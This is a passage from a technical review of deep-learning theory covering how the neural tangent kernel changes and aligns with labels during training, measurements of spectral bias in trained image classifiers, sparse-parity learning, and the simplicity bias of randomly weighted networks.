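
How much the kernel changes depends on the starting weights. Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and the target is x₁. If a starts at 10 and w at zero, w only has to grow to a length of 0.1 to fit the target. The second term then contributes 0.01, compared with 100 from the first, so the kernel hardly changes, which is called lazy training.

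The table shows what happens if a starts at 0.01 and w starts with length 0.01, pointing along x₂, the wrong direction. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Alignment is the measure α(f) from the previous section.

| Time | Angle between w and the target direction | Alignment of x₁ (the target) | Alignment of x₂ | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 100% |
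| 1 | 40° | 0.00038 | 0.00034 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 6° | 0.020 | 0.010 | 98% |
| 5 | 1° | 0.71 | 0.36 | 42% |
| 8 | under 1° | 2.0 | 1.0 | under 0.01% |

The kernel favours x₂ at the start of training and x₁ at the end. If the kernel were frozen at its starting value, the loss would take about 3,500 units of time to halve, but the network takes about 5. Most of that difference arises because the whole kernel grows, and the rest because its direction changes.

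### Alignment before the loss falls

In the table, w has nearly finished turning by time 3, when the loss has barely fallen. Early in training the output is close to zero, so the error is almost exactly the target. As a result, a grows at a rate proportional to the part of w along the target, and that part grows at a rate proportional to a. Both increase exponentially, while the part of w in the wrong direction stays the same. Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the fall in the loss by about 2.3 units of time but doesn't delay the turn.

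Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at around time 50, and the loss began to fall at around time 300. The kernel changed only in size after that, so regression with the final kernel gave nearly the same predictions as the trained network, whereas regression with the initial kernel did not. They saw the same effect in a small convolutional residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images with Adam.

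However, they had whitened the images in these experiments, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, w first turns towards the average of the label times the input, which may not be the direction that fits the labels. For example, if the two coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 and the target is x₁ + x₂, w first turns towards (4, 1), but the solution lies along (1, 1). These are 31° apart, so the kernel still has to rotate while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues found that silent alignment was weaker on unwhitened data. Ordinary photographs are far from white, so their kernels probably keep rotating during the main part of training.

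### How fast the kernel changes in image networks

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured when a network's kernel becomes good enough to replace the network. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs, linearised it, and then trained only the linearised version.

Linearising the network after three or four epochs of ordinary training gave a test error at most a third of the initial kernel's. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the network normally throughout. The kernel changed very quickly for the first two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate. A run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern, so scheduled reductions in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

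The size of the training steps does not fully explain the gap either. When Fort and colleagues continued ordinary training from the moment of linearisation with a very low learning rate, it still did better during the first few epochs than the linearised version.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that the kernel kept improving at a uniform rate through most of training, and they disagree that most of the useful change happens early. This is partly a difference in emphasis, because the kernels of Fort and colleagues also improved well after the first few epochs.

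Vyas and colleagues also measured how test error falls with more data, which is a better comparison than accuracy at a single dataset size. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of images, and the last column follows from the exponent.

| Model | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
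| Empirical kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |

Changing the learning rate, removing momentum or using full-batch gradient descent did not eliminate the network's advantage. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so making the network 64 times as wide did not bring it close to the infinite-width kernel's rate. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the network improved at first as it got wider, then got worse, moving towards the infinite-width kernel's error. On this task, the fixed-kernel limit therefore learns less well than a network of ordinary width. Claim 3, that practical networks follow the kernel, fails for the rate at which they learn from data.

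In another experiment, they trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, extracted each network's final kernel and used it to fit the same 500 images. The kernels from larger training sets gave lower errors. Since every kernel was fitted to the same 500 labels, the improvement must have come from how the earlier training had changed the kernel.

### Growing alignment with the labels

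In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenvectors during training. For a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they computed the kernel for batches of 100 images and ten classes, which gives 1,000 eigenvalues. Early in training, the effective rank, a measure of how many eigenvalues matter, fell to less than 10% of its initial value. The top 40 eigenvalues then made up more than 70% of the total. Meanwhile, the kernel's alignment with the class labels rose on both training and test images.

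In a simpler task, a network was trained to tell whether points in a square lay inside a central disc. After some training, the disc's circular boundary appeared in the top eigenfunctions. This limits claim 2, because the shape of the top eigenfunctions after training depends on the task, and a task with a sharp boundary can make them change rapidly.

*A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (Shan and Bordelon, 2021) tested whether the kernel's change in direction speeds up training, apart from its growth in size. It compared a network with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with gradient descent using the frozen initial kernel. The network's loss fell much faster. Scaling the frozen kernel up to the size of the final one did not close the gap, so the change in direction also sped up training.

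They also worked out what would happen if the gradients themselves moved in whatever direction lowered the loss fastest, at a speed set by a number γ. In this model, the sum of the kernel matrix and γrrᵀ, where r is the residual, stays constant. If the initial outputs are zero, r starts at −y and ends at zero, so the final kernel is

K_final = K₀ + γyyᵀ,

where K₀ is the initial kernel. This is the same kind of label term as in the one-unit network. Shan and Bordelon predicted that alignment would be stronger in deeper networks and confirmed it in networks with rectified linear units. In networks with one output per class, they found that the kernel of each output aligned most strongly with its own class.

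Alignment doesn't always rise steadily. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examined grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it generalises. In some runs the alignment rose throughout, and in others it rose and fell. The kernel was changing before the network began to generalise, which counts against an earlier theory that a network behaves like a fixed kernel until that point.

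The learning rate also affects the final alignment. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes at several learning rates, stopping at roughly the same training loss. Larger learning rates moved label power towards the leading eigenvectors of the final kernel. With large steps, the kernel's largest eigenvalue repeatedly rises and falls around a limit set by the step size. Alignment grew by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while that eigenvalue was falling and changed by between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while it was rising. A small vision transformer behaved similarly.

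The one-unit kernel may explain why. Once the network fits the labels, its kernel matrix is a² times the inner products of the inputs, plus a label term, yyᵀ/a². If the first term supplies the largest eigenvalue, lowering that eigenvalue requires a smaller a, which makes the label term larger. For example, halving a² halves the first term and doubles the label term. Jiang and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer linear networks, whose kernel has the same form.

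Marreddy and Liu found that label power stays proportional to the square of the eigenvalue throughout training. This is compatible with the shift towards the leading eigenvectors, because their law excludes the top few eigenvectors.

### Targets that depend on a few input directions

A changing kernel should help most with targets that are hard to learn with the initial kernel. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. The extreme case is a single hidden unit, which depends on one direction. If the input has d dimensions, a network with one hidden unit can learn this target from about d log d examples, which is about 7,000 when d = 1,000. With a rotation-invariant kernel, the error stays above a fixed level even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

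Yet kernels do well on some image datasets. To explain this, Ghorbani and colleagues considered d-dimensional inputs with variance r² in d₀ signal directions and variance 1 in the rest. The target depends only on the signal directions, but the kernel has no information about which those are. They proved that the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ is about the ℓ-th power of an effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². The table applies this result to the sizes in their simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16.

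| Variance of the signal directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 64 or more | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

When the data vary enough along the signal directions, the kernel does as well as it would if it were given those directions in advance. When the data vary no more along them than along other directions, the kernel cannot feasibly learn the same target. In the simulations, trained networks had much lower test errors than the kernel. Their errors depended less on the variance along the signal directions, but still rose when it was small.

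For photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues take the signal directions to be the low image frequencies, which are the coarse patterns in which photographs vary most. They suggest that kernels do well because the labels depend mostly on these same patterns. This hypothesis is about image frequency, so it supports claim 2 only if the labels also vary slowly with those patterns.

One experiment tested the idea by adding noise to the high image frequencies of Fashion-MNIST, in both the training and the test images. The noise left the coarse patterns unchanged, but they accounted for less of the variation between images. On the original images, a two-layer network and the kernels had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell quickly and the network's fell much more slowly.

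The second test replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so only the fine detail could reveal the class. Again the kernels lost accuracy faster than the trained networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and, with convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. So the kernel's success depends more than a trained network's on the useful patterns being the ones that vary most.

### Sparse parities

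A sparse parity is the parity of only k of the input bits. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible parities. Checking each one against 20 random examples would identify the right three bits about 98% of the time.

All 19,600 parities have the same learnability under a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs. The conservation law of Simon and colleagues limits the sum of these learnabilities to the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, each parity therefore has a learnability of at most about 5%, and its squared error is at least 90% of the maximum.

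In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer networks and several other architectures to compute the parity of 2, 3 or 4 bits of a 10-, 20- or 30-bit input, with new random examples at every step. For most architectures, every combination of parity size and input length had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

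The network was making progress during the plateau. The gradient for each weight depends on the average of the label multiplied by one input bit and by a function of the whole input. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit from the parity and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit leaves a product of k + 1 bits. The average involving fewer bits is usually larger, so gradient descent gradually increases the relevant weights relative to the others. Barak and colleagues proved that this gap drives learning in some settings, and they ruled out random search as the way the network finds the bits.

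*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a proof that stochastic gradient descent can learn the parity of k out of d bits from about d^(k−1) examples when k is at least 2. With 1,000 bits, that is about 1,000 examples for k = 2 and a million for k = 3, up to constants, while the kernel has to cover 499,500 possible pairs or 166 million possible triples. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proved that ordinary minibatch training of a two-layer network learns the k = 2 case from a nearly optimal number of examples.

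The proof covers a wider class of functions, for which k is the largest number of new bits the network must find at once. The merged staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ adds one bit with each term, so learning it takes only about d examples, even though its last term is a parity of three bits. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) found that fully connected networks beat their initial kernels by orders of magnitude on such functions once they had more than about 1,000 examples.

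According to the strong form of Claim 4, targets poorly aligned with the initial kernel should be hard to learn. These functions are clear counterexamples for trained networks, although they are artificial.

### Why final alignment cannot explain easy labels

Training on the labels makes the kernel much better aligned with them. Because training produces this alignment, it can't be the reason the labels were easy to learn, so replacing the initial kernel with the final one would not repair the proposal.

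The model of Shan and Bordelon shows how little the final alignment may say. Let q = yᵀK₀⁻¹y, the quantity in the complexity measure of Arora and colleagues. For the final kernel K₀ + γyyᵀ, it becomes

q/(1 + γq),

which is less than 1/γ for any labels at all. With a large γ, even random labels get a small value. Jiang and colleagues report that a normalised version of this quantity drops when the alignment shifts, and they connect the drop with better generalisation. They also observed that the test loss improved, which is evidence in its own right. But the bound of Arora and colleagues applies to a kernel chosen without knowledge of the labels, so a lower value for the final kernel guarantees nothing.

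Göring and colleagues directly measured how much the kernel changes during training. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. In fully connected networks on staircase functions, the amount of change differed between true and shuffled labels, but multiplying the network's output by a constant removed the difference and hardly affected the test error.

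A network can also have strong alignment but mediocre test accuracy. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Canatar and Pehlevan trained 36 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and examined the kernels formed by each layer's activations. In one network, the kernels of the last two layers were nearly perfectly aligned with the training labels, but the network scored only 75.2% on test images, compared with 94.7% for the best network. Across all 36 networks, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.53 with the last layer's alignment on training images and 0.85 with its alignment on test images.

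Alignment on test images is more informative because the network has not seen those labels. Baratin and colleagues trained a network on partly random labels. While test accuracy was still rising, the kernel aligned much better with the correct labels of test images than with the noisy labels of the training images. The kernel therefore aligned with the real pattern before it aligned with the noise. This helps explain why the network generalised, but it doesn't explain why training finds the real pattern first.

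### What the initial kernel still determines

One answer is that the initial kernel decides which part of the labels changes the kernel first. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) calculated the effect of one gradient step on the inner products between hidden activations in very wide linear networks. The step adds a multiple of

(Kₓy)(Kₓy)ᵀ,

where Kₓ is the matrix of inner products between inputs. The multiple grows with the square of the learning rate and with depth. It is 5 times as large in the second layer as in the first, and 385 times as large in the tenth.

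The new term points along Kₓy rather than y. Multiplying by Kₓ scales the labels' component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. If the labels have equal power on two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the new term has 100 times as much power on the first. At least in linear networks, the kernel therefore aligns first with the part of the labels that was already aligned with it.

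The one-unit network also suggests why the initial kernel predicted the order of learning but not the learning times in Karkada and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the target is a single input coordinate with variance v, divided by √v to give it variance 1. The initial kernel's eigenvalue for this target is proportional to v, so with a fixed kernel the learning time would be proportional to 1/v. But in the small-weight case, a and w grow exponentially at the rate √v, so the learning time is proportional to 1/√v, apart from a logarithmic factor. Karkada and colleagues measured the same square-root relationship in nonlinear networks.

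*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) proved that if a function of bits has almost no correlation with the units of a randomly initialised, fully connected network, then noisy gradient descent cannot learn it in a reasonable number of steps. Sparse parities are consistent with this result because, when the number of bits k in the parity is small and fixed, their initial correlation is small but large enough for training to amplify.

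*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) studies a network that physicists use to describe the particles inside a proton. It uses a kernel frozen partway through training to separate the trained function into a part inherited from earlier outputs and a part that comes from the data. The data part dominates late in training. But that part depends on a kernel that has already changed, so the split doesn't show how much of the network's final accuracy comes from the initial kernel and how much from later changes.

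A more direct measure is Göring and colleagues' feature learning gap, the test error of regression with the initial kernel minus that of the trained network. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gap was small up to about 10,000 training images. On staircase functions, it was already very large at a few thousand examples. The initial kernel can therefore account for most of the accuracy on photographs when data are scarce. But on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, Fort and colleagues found that letting the kernel change for a few epochs cut the error by at least two thirds.

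## Measuring the frequencies of trained image classifiers

A network's kernel changes so much during training that its initial eigenfunctions don't determine the function the network finally learns. A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the outputs of trained image classifiers vary with their inputs. If networks generalise because they learn low-frequency functions, the most accurate networks should also be the smoothest.

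### Frequency in thousands of dimensions

An ordinary Fourier transform needs the function's values on a regular grid. A grid with ten points along each axis has 10 points for a function of one variable and 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so researchers measure something narrower.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, used a single direction. They computed

ŷ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−2πik zⱼ),

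where zⱼ is the position of image j along the dataset's first principal component, and yⱼ is 1 for images of one class and 0 for the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks' outputs matched the labels at low k first. The labels themselves also looked mostly low-frequency, but random labels would too. If one image in ten has the label 1 at random, ŷ is 0.1 at k = 0 and stays large at low k because the images form a broad cloud. At high k only random scatter remains, about 0.0013 for 50,000 images.

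Xu and colleagues covered all directions at once by replacing each image's label with an average of all images' labels, weighted toward closer images. They called this average the low-frequency part of the labels and the remainder the high-frequency part. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the error on the low-frequency part shrank faster. This measure does not depend on the network's kernel, but it defines a label as low-frequency to the extent that similar images share it, so the test can't distinguish claim 2 from the everyday statement about similar inputs.

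Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, reduce the comparison to one number. They choose a cutoff with half of the target's variance on each side, split the network's error at the cutoff and compute

(E_high − E_low)/(E_high + E_low).

The result is 0 if the network fits both halves equally well and close to 1 if nearly all the remaining error is high-frequency. It stayed above 0.8 for most of training when a network learned to predict a picture's colours from pixel coordinates, a function with only two inputs. One of the two methods avoids the grid but requires the density of the data at every point, which is very hard to estimate for photographs. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) still reports no known reliable way to measure the frequency of a function of many variables from scattered points.

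### Adding a wave to the labels

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used two indirect methods on modern classifiers. The first extends the MNIST experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels. For an image x, they compute

S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖x‖ − average length))),

where f is the chosen frequency and α is at most 0.5. They then multiply the original label by 1 − S and divide the remaining S equally among the ten classes. Where S is 0.5, for example, the correct class gets 0.55 and each other class 0.05. The confidence of the labels therefore rises and falls with the length of the image vector. After normalisation, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, and at f = 0.04 one full wave takes 25 units of length.

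To see when a network fits the wave, they take its validation loss on the original labels and subtract its validation loss on the altered ones. For an image with S = 0.5, the difference is about −3.1 if the network gives the correct class 99% probability and −1.1 if its outputs match the altered label. The difference therefore dips while the network has learned the classes but not the wave. A shallower dip means the network fits the wave more easily.

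The tested frequencies ranged from 0 to 0.1. The networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Three of the six networks failed to fit the wave at 0.04. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, delayed the learning of high frequencies. These results show that practical image networks also learn low frequencies first, although only for functions of an image's length.

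Wider networks fitted a wave of frequency 0.039 more easily than narrower ones of the same design. They were also slightly more accurate on ordinary labels, so the networks with a stronger bias towards low frequencies did not generalise better.

### Following straight lines between images

The label wave changes the training data, so it cannot show how ordinary data or data augmentation affects a network. The second method works on networks that have already been trained. It blends two validation images x₀ and x₁ in gradually changing proportions:

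x(λ) = (1 − λ)x₀ + λx₁, with λ running from 0 to 1.

A path usually contains 50 to 100 equally spaced images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each class's predicted probability along the path, averaged the magnitudes over the classes, and calculated the share of the result above a frequency of 0.05, or one oscillation per 20 images. They checked the method on label waves of known frequency, and the measured share rose with the frequency.

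For CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 paths within classes (200 for each of the ten classes) and 9,000 between classes (200 for each of the 45 pairs). For ImageNet they used 50 paths within each of the 1,000 classes and 1,000 between classes. The table lists the networks. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are for training without data augmentation.

| Dataset | Architecture | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual networks, widths 32 and 160 | 89.4%, 90.2% |
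| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake residual networks, widths 32, 96 and 112 | 92.2%, 93.5%, 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 95.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 | 76.1%, 78.5%, 79.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformers, small and standard | 64.3%, 75.1% |
| ImageNet | DeiT, transformers trained to imitate another network: small, class-token and standard | 80.1%, 81.5%, 81.7% |
| ImageNet | CoAtNet-0, which combines convolution and attention: BF16 and standard | 78.4%, 81.7% |

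### Flatter within classes, steeper between them

On CIFAR-10, more accurate networks varied less along paths within a class and more along paths between classes. The same change appeared with longer training, better architectures, more training images, better data augmentation and self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an earlier network of the same design.

The more accurate networks had higher frequencies overall, so smoother is not always better. This can happen because a function that is flat where the images are has to be steeper elsewhere. For a one-dimensional example, suppose one class lies between −2 and −1 and has the label −1, while the other lies between 1 and 2 and has the label +1. The straight line x/1.5 is very smooth, but its output varies from 0.67 to 1.33 within the second class. A function that is constant within each class fits the labels exactly,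 but it has to rise from −1 to 1 in the gap, which takes a steeper slope and adds high frequencies.

For the original proposal, this means that low overall frequency cannot distinguish the better classifiers. A more accurate rule would be that the function should vary little among images of the same class, but this rule depends on the labels, so it comes close to describing good classification.

Part of the pattern also follows from how frequency is measured, because better accuracy automatically lowers the measured value within classes. A path within a class has to cross a boundary if the network misclassifies only one end. If errors are independent, at least one end is misclassified on about 20% of paths for the least accurate CIFAR-10 network and 8% for the most accurate.

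Confidence has a similar effect. In a two-class network, a score z gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−sz)), where s is the scale of the scores. If z varies from 1 to 2 within a class, the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88 when s = 1, but only from 0.993 to 0.99995 when s = 5. At the boundary between the classes, the probability changes five times as fast with s = 5 as with s = 1. Multiplying the scores by five therefore makes the output flatter within classes and steeper between them, without changing any classifications.

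The Fourier transform also treats a path as if it repeated, so a difference between its two ends counts as a sudden jump. On a path of 60 images where one class's probability goes from 0 to 1, the high-frequency share is about 28% if the probability jumps in the middle and 33% if it rises in a straight line. The measure therefore cannot show how sharp a boundary is. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that higher frequencies are expected between classes, since the prediction has to change somewhere. Their results are good evidence that accurate classifiers are not uniformly smoother, but weaker evidence that flatness within classes makes networks generalise.

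On ImageNet, the gap between the two kinds of path grew during training for all ten networks. But the frequency within classes did not always fall. It rose strongly in the CoAtNets, even though one of them tied for the highest accuracy. ResNet-50 varied less within classes of similar images and more within diverse classes, but the CoAtNets showed no clear relationship of this kind.

### Which image frequencies matter

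To connect function frequency with image frequency, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues replaced the image's length in the label wave with its component along a striped pattern. They kept f at 0.038 and varied only the fineness of the stripes. All six CIFAR-10 networks fitted the wave most easily when the pattern had a low but nonzero image frequency.

They suggest three possible causes but could not separate them. First, photographs contain more low-frequency content, which may give the network a denser sample of the wave in those directions. The theory for uneven data predicts faster learning where data are dense. Second, the high-frequency content of photographs has small amplitudes. Third, convolutional networks may favour some image frequencies whatever the data.

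Amplitude can have a large effect. In photographs, amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to image frequency, so if images typically vary by 5 units along a coarse pattern, they vary by about 0.5 along one ten times as fine. At f = 0.038, the argument of the sine then varies by about 1.2 radians along the coarse pattern and 0.12 along the fine one, so the fine pattern adds nearly the same amount of noise to every label. This agrees with the earlier finding that pixel covariance affects which functions are easy. But the linear tasks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that architecture can create preferences even when the data vary equally in all directions. Repeating the experiment with fully connected networks, or with images rescaled to vary equally in every direction, could help separate the effects of amplitude and architecture.

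Networks also use fine patterns. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 images into two parts at a chosen image frequency. It shows several images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, and incorrectly from the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original.

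They also trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of the images and tested them on ordinary images. A larger cutoff moves content from the high-frequency part to the low-frequency part. Every network reached at least 93% accuracy on its training images.

| Cutoff | Trained on low frequencies: test accuracy | Trained on high frequencies: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
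| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The test may underestimate how useful the high frequencies are, because ordinary images contain strong coarse patterns that those networks never saw in training. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a test that reduces this problem by filling the missing frequencies with content from randomly chosen images, so the network saw all frequencies but only some of them matched the label. A ResNet-18 could again fit the training images from either the low or the high frequencies, but it generalised poorly from the high ones.

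Wang and colleagues also compared training on true labels with training on shuffled ones. After one epoch on true labels, the network classified about 40% of the training images correctly from their coarsest content alone. With shuffled labels, it barely learned to use that content. This suggests that the preference for coarse patterns comes partly from the labels, not just the network. Shuffling removes any real connection between coarse patterns and classes, so the network has to memorise individual images.

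The preference for low image frequencies may be brief. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tested a ResNet-50 on blurred images and found that it depended no more on low frequencies at epoch 10 than at epoch 195. A vision transformer gave the same result at epochs 5 and 140. Neither test covers the first epoch, when Wang and colleagues saw a strong preference.

### When coarse patterns become a shortcut

Learning coarse patterns first helps only if those patterns predict the label on new images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where fine texture matters more than shape, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They expressed each image as a sum of waves, grouped the waves by image frequency, and removed groups from both the training and test images.

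Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy by up to 10%. On the ground dataset, which has 40 classes, a ResNet-50 averaged 69.0% accuracy over six training settings. Removing only the lowest frequency, which is each picture's average colour, raised this to 76.0%, and removing the lowest four frequency groups raised it to 76.8%. The network had relied on background features such as shading and camera effects, although the finer texture predicted the class better.

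This is a clear case where fast learning and good generalisation do not go together. The improvement on ordinary test images is especially informative because the networks had less information and did not have to cope with a change of setting. In kernel terms, coarse patterns may take up learnability that would otherwise go to the texture. The researchers also rescaled the images after removing the low frequencies, which made the remaining texture stronger relative to the network's other settings, so some of the gain may come from making the texture easier to learn.

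Relying on coarse content also made the networks vulnerable to simulated fog, which mostly changes low image frequencies. Fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, and training without those frequencies recovered up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, removing low frequencies raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.6%, and removing more than six frequency groups reduced it sharply. Removal did not always help on texture tasks either, and it made vision transformers less accurate on the fabric images, probably because the clothes and backgrounds still contained misleading coarse patterns.

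Even within generated-image detection, relying on low image frequencies can be a harmful shortcut or can help, depending on where the useful differences lie. When Şirin and colleagues trained a network to detect images from one generator and tested it on another's, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 25%. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that several detectors correctly relied on low frequencies. It swapped low and high frequencies between real photographs and regenerated copies, and the detectors' classifications mostly followed the low frequencies, where the copies differed from the originals.

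All of these experiments concern image frequency, so they do not show that texture tasks need high-frequency functions.

### What straight lines miss

Blending two photographs produces something like a double exposure. If the images are unrelated, the midpoint also has about 30% less contrast. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018) also points out that blending pixel values leads away from realistic images. Networks usually aren't trained on such blends, so their behaviour along most of a path between two photographs may have little to do with their accuracy on photographs.

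Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both networks classified points on a flower-shaped curve almost perfectly, but they made very different predictions away from the curve.

Mixup data augmentation is an exception, because it trains networks on blended images with blended labels. In experiments by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, mild Mixup lowered the frequency within classes, but strong Mixup could raise it and reduced accuracy. So even training on blends does not guarantee a smoother function along them.

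In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020) stayed closer to the data by measuring outputs along short segments in random directions around 500 training images. They used raw scores instead of probabilities to avoid the effect of confidence. They trained ResNets and VGG networks on three image datasets with 10% of the labels shuffled. The share of high frequencies grew while the networks memorised the shuffled labels. It later fell, even though the networks still remembered those labels, and the test error began to fall again at about the same time.

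One experiment used 102 training points on two line segments in three dimensions, with one point labelled wrongly. As the network memorised that point, high frequencies kept increasing along the line of data, but the function became flatter along a perpendicular line. A random direction from a photograph leads mostly away from other photographs, so the measurements on image networks probably reflect this flattening and miss the high frequencies needed to fit the wrong labels.

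Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest using image generators to make more realistic paths. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) supports this idea, finding that only 2.4% of 500,000 paths between realistic images in a generator's internal space strayed far into unrealistic images. But these paths curve through pixel space, and as the flower-shaped curve showed, a function that varies slowly in pixel space can vary quickly along a curved path. Measurements along such paths would show how fast a classifier's output changes between plausible photographs. That rate may matter more for generalisation, but it is not the frequency that the theory on circles and spheres describes.

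## Networks with random weights and networks trained without gradients

According to the original proposal, gradient descent produces smooth functions because it fits the top eigenvectors first. A rival view is that the architecture is responsible. If most settings of a network's weights give simple functions, almost any method that fits the training data should find one that generalises. The order in which gradient descent learns would hardly matter, and claim 4, that label alignment explains generalisation, would be wrong about the cause. Researchers have tested the rival view by examining networks with random weights and by training networks without gradients.

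### How often random weights give each function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network small enough to count its functions. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units, and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such lists. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

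If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r),

so the most common function alone accounts for about 1% of random networks. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed this.

The complexity measure was a count based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which builds a list from left to right by copying pieces that have already appeared. A list of 128 zeros needs very few pieces, and an irregular list needs many. All the common functions had low complexity. Results were similar for the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and for two measures of how readily the output changes when the input changes. These two sensitivity measures come closest to function frequency.

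A theorem from information theory suggested this result in advance. For a broad class of maps from random inputs to outputs, the probability of an output f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is roughly the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b do not depend on f. This rules out common functions with long descriptions, but a function with a short description can still be rare. The parity of all seven bits is a likely example.

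The bias is also less extreme than the 1% figure may suggest. If the 1/(89r) law held for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the million most common ones would cover only about 16% of random networks, and half of all random networks would compute functions outside the top 10¹⁹. Ten billion draws are too few to test the law at such low frequencies. If it does hold there, a typical random network computes a function that is much simpler than a random list of outputs, but not very simple.

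### Which components make random networks simple

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured function frequency directly. It evaluated networks with two inputs on a regular grid and took the Fourier transform of their outputs. Its complexity score is the average frequency, weighted by amplitude. For example, a function with amplitude 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 scores 1.9. Two other scores, based on polynomial degree and on compression, agreed closely with it.

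Virtually all random networks with rectified linear units had low scores, but this was not true of neural networks in general.

| Component | Effect on random networks |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Low complexity at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian units | Complexity rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Low complexity with every type of unit, at any depth |
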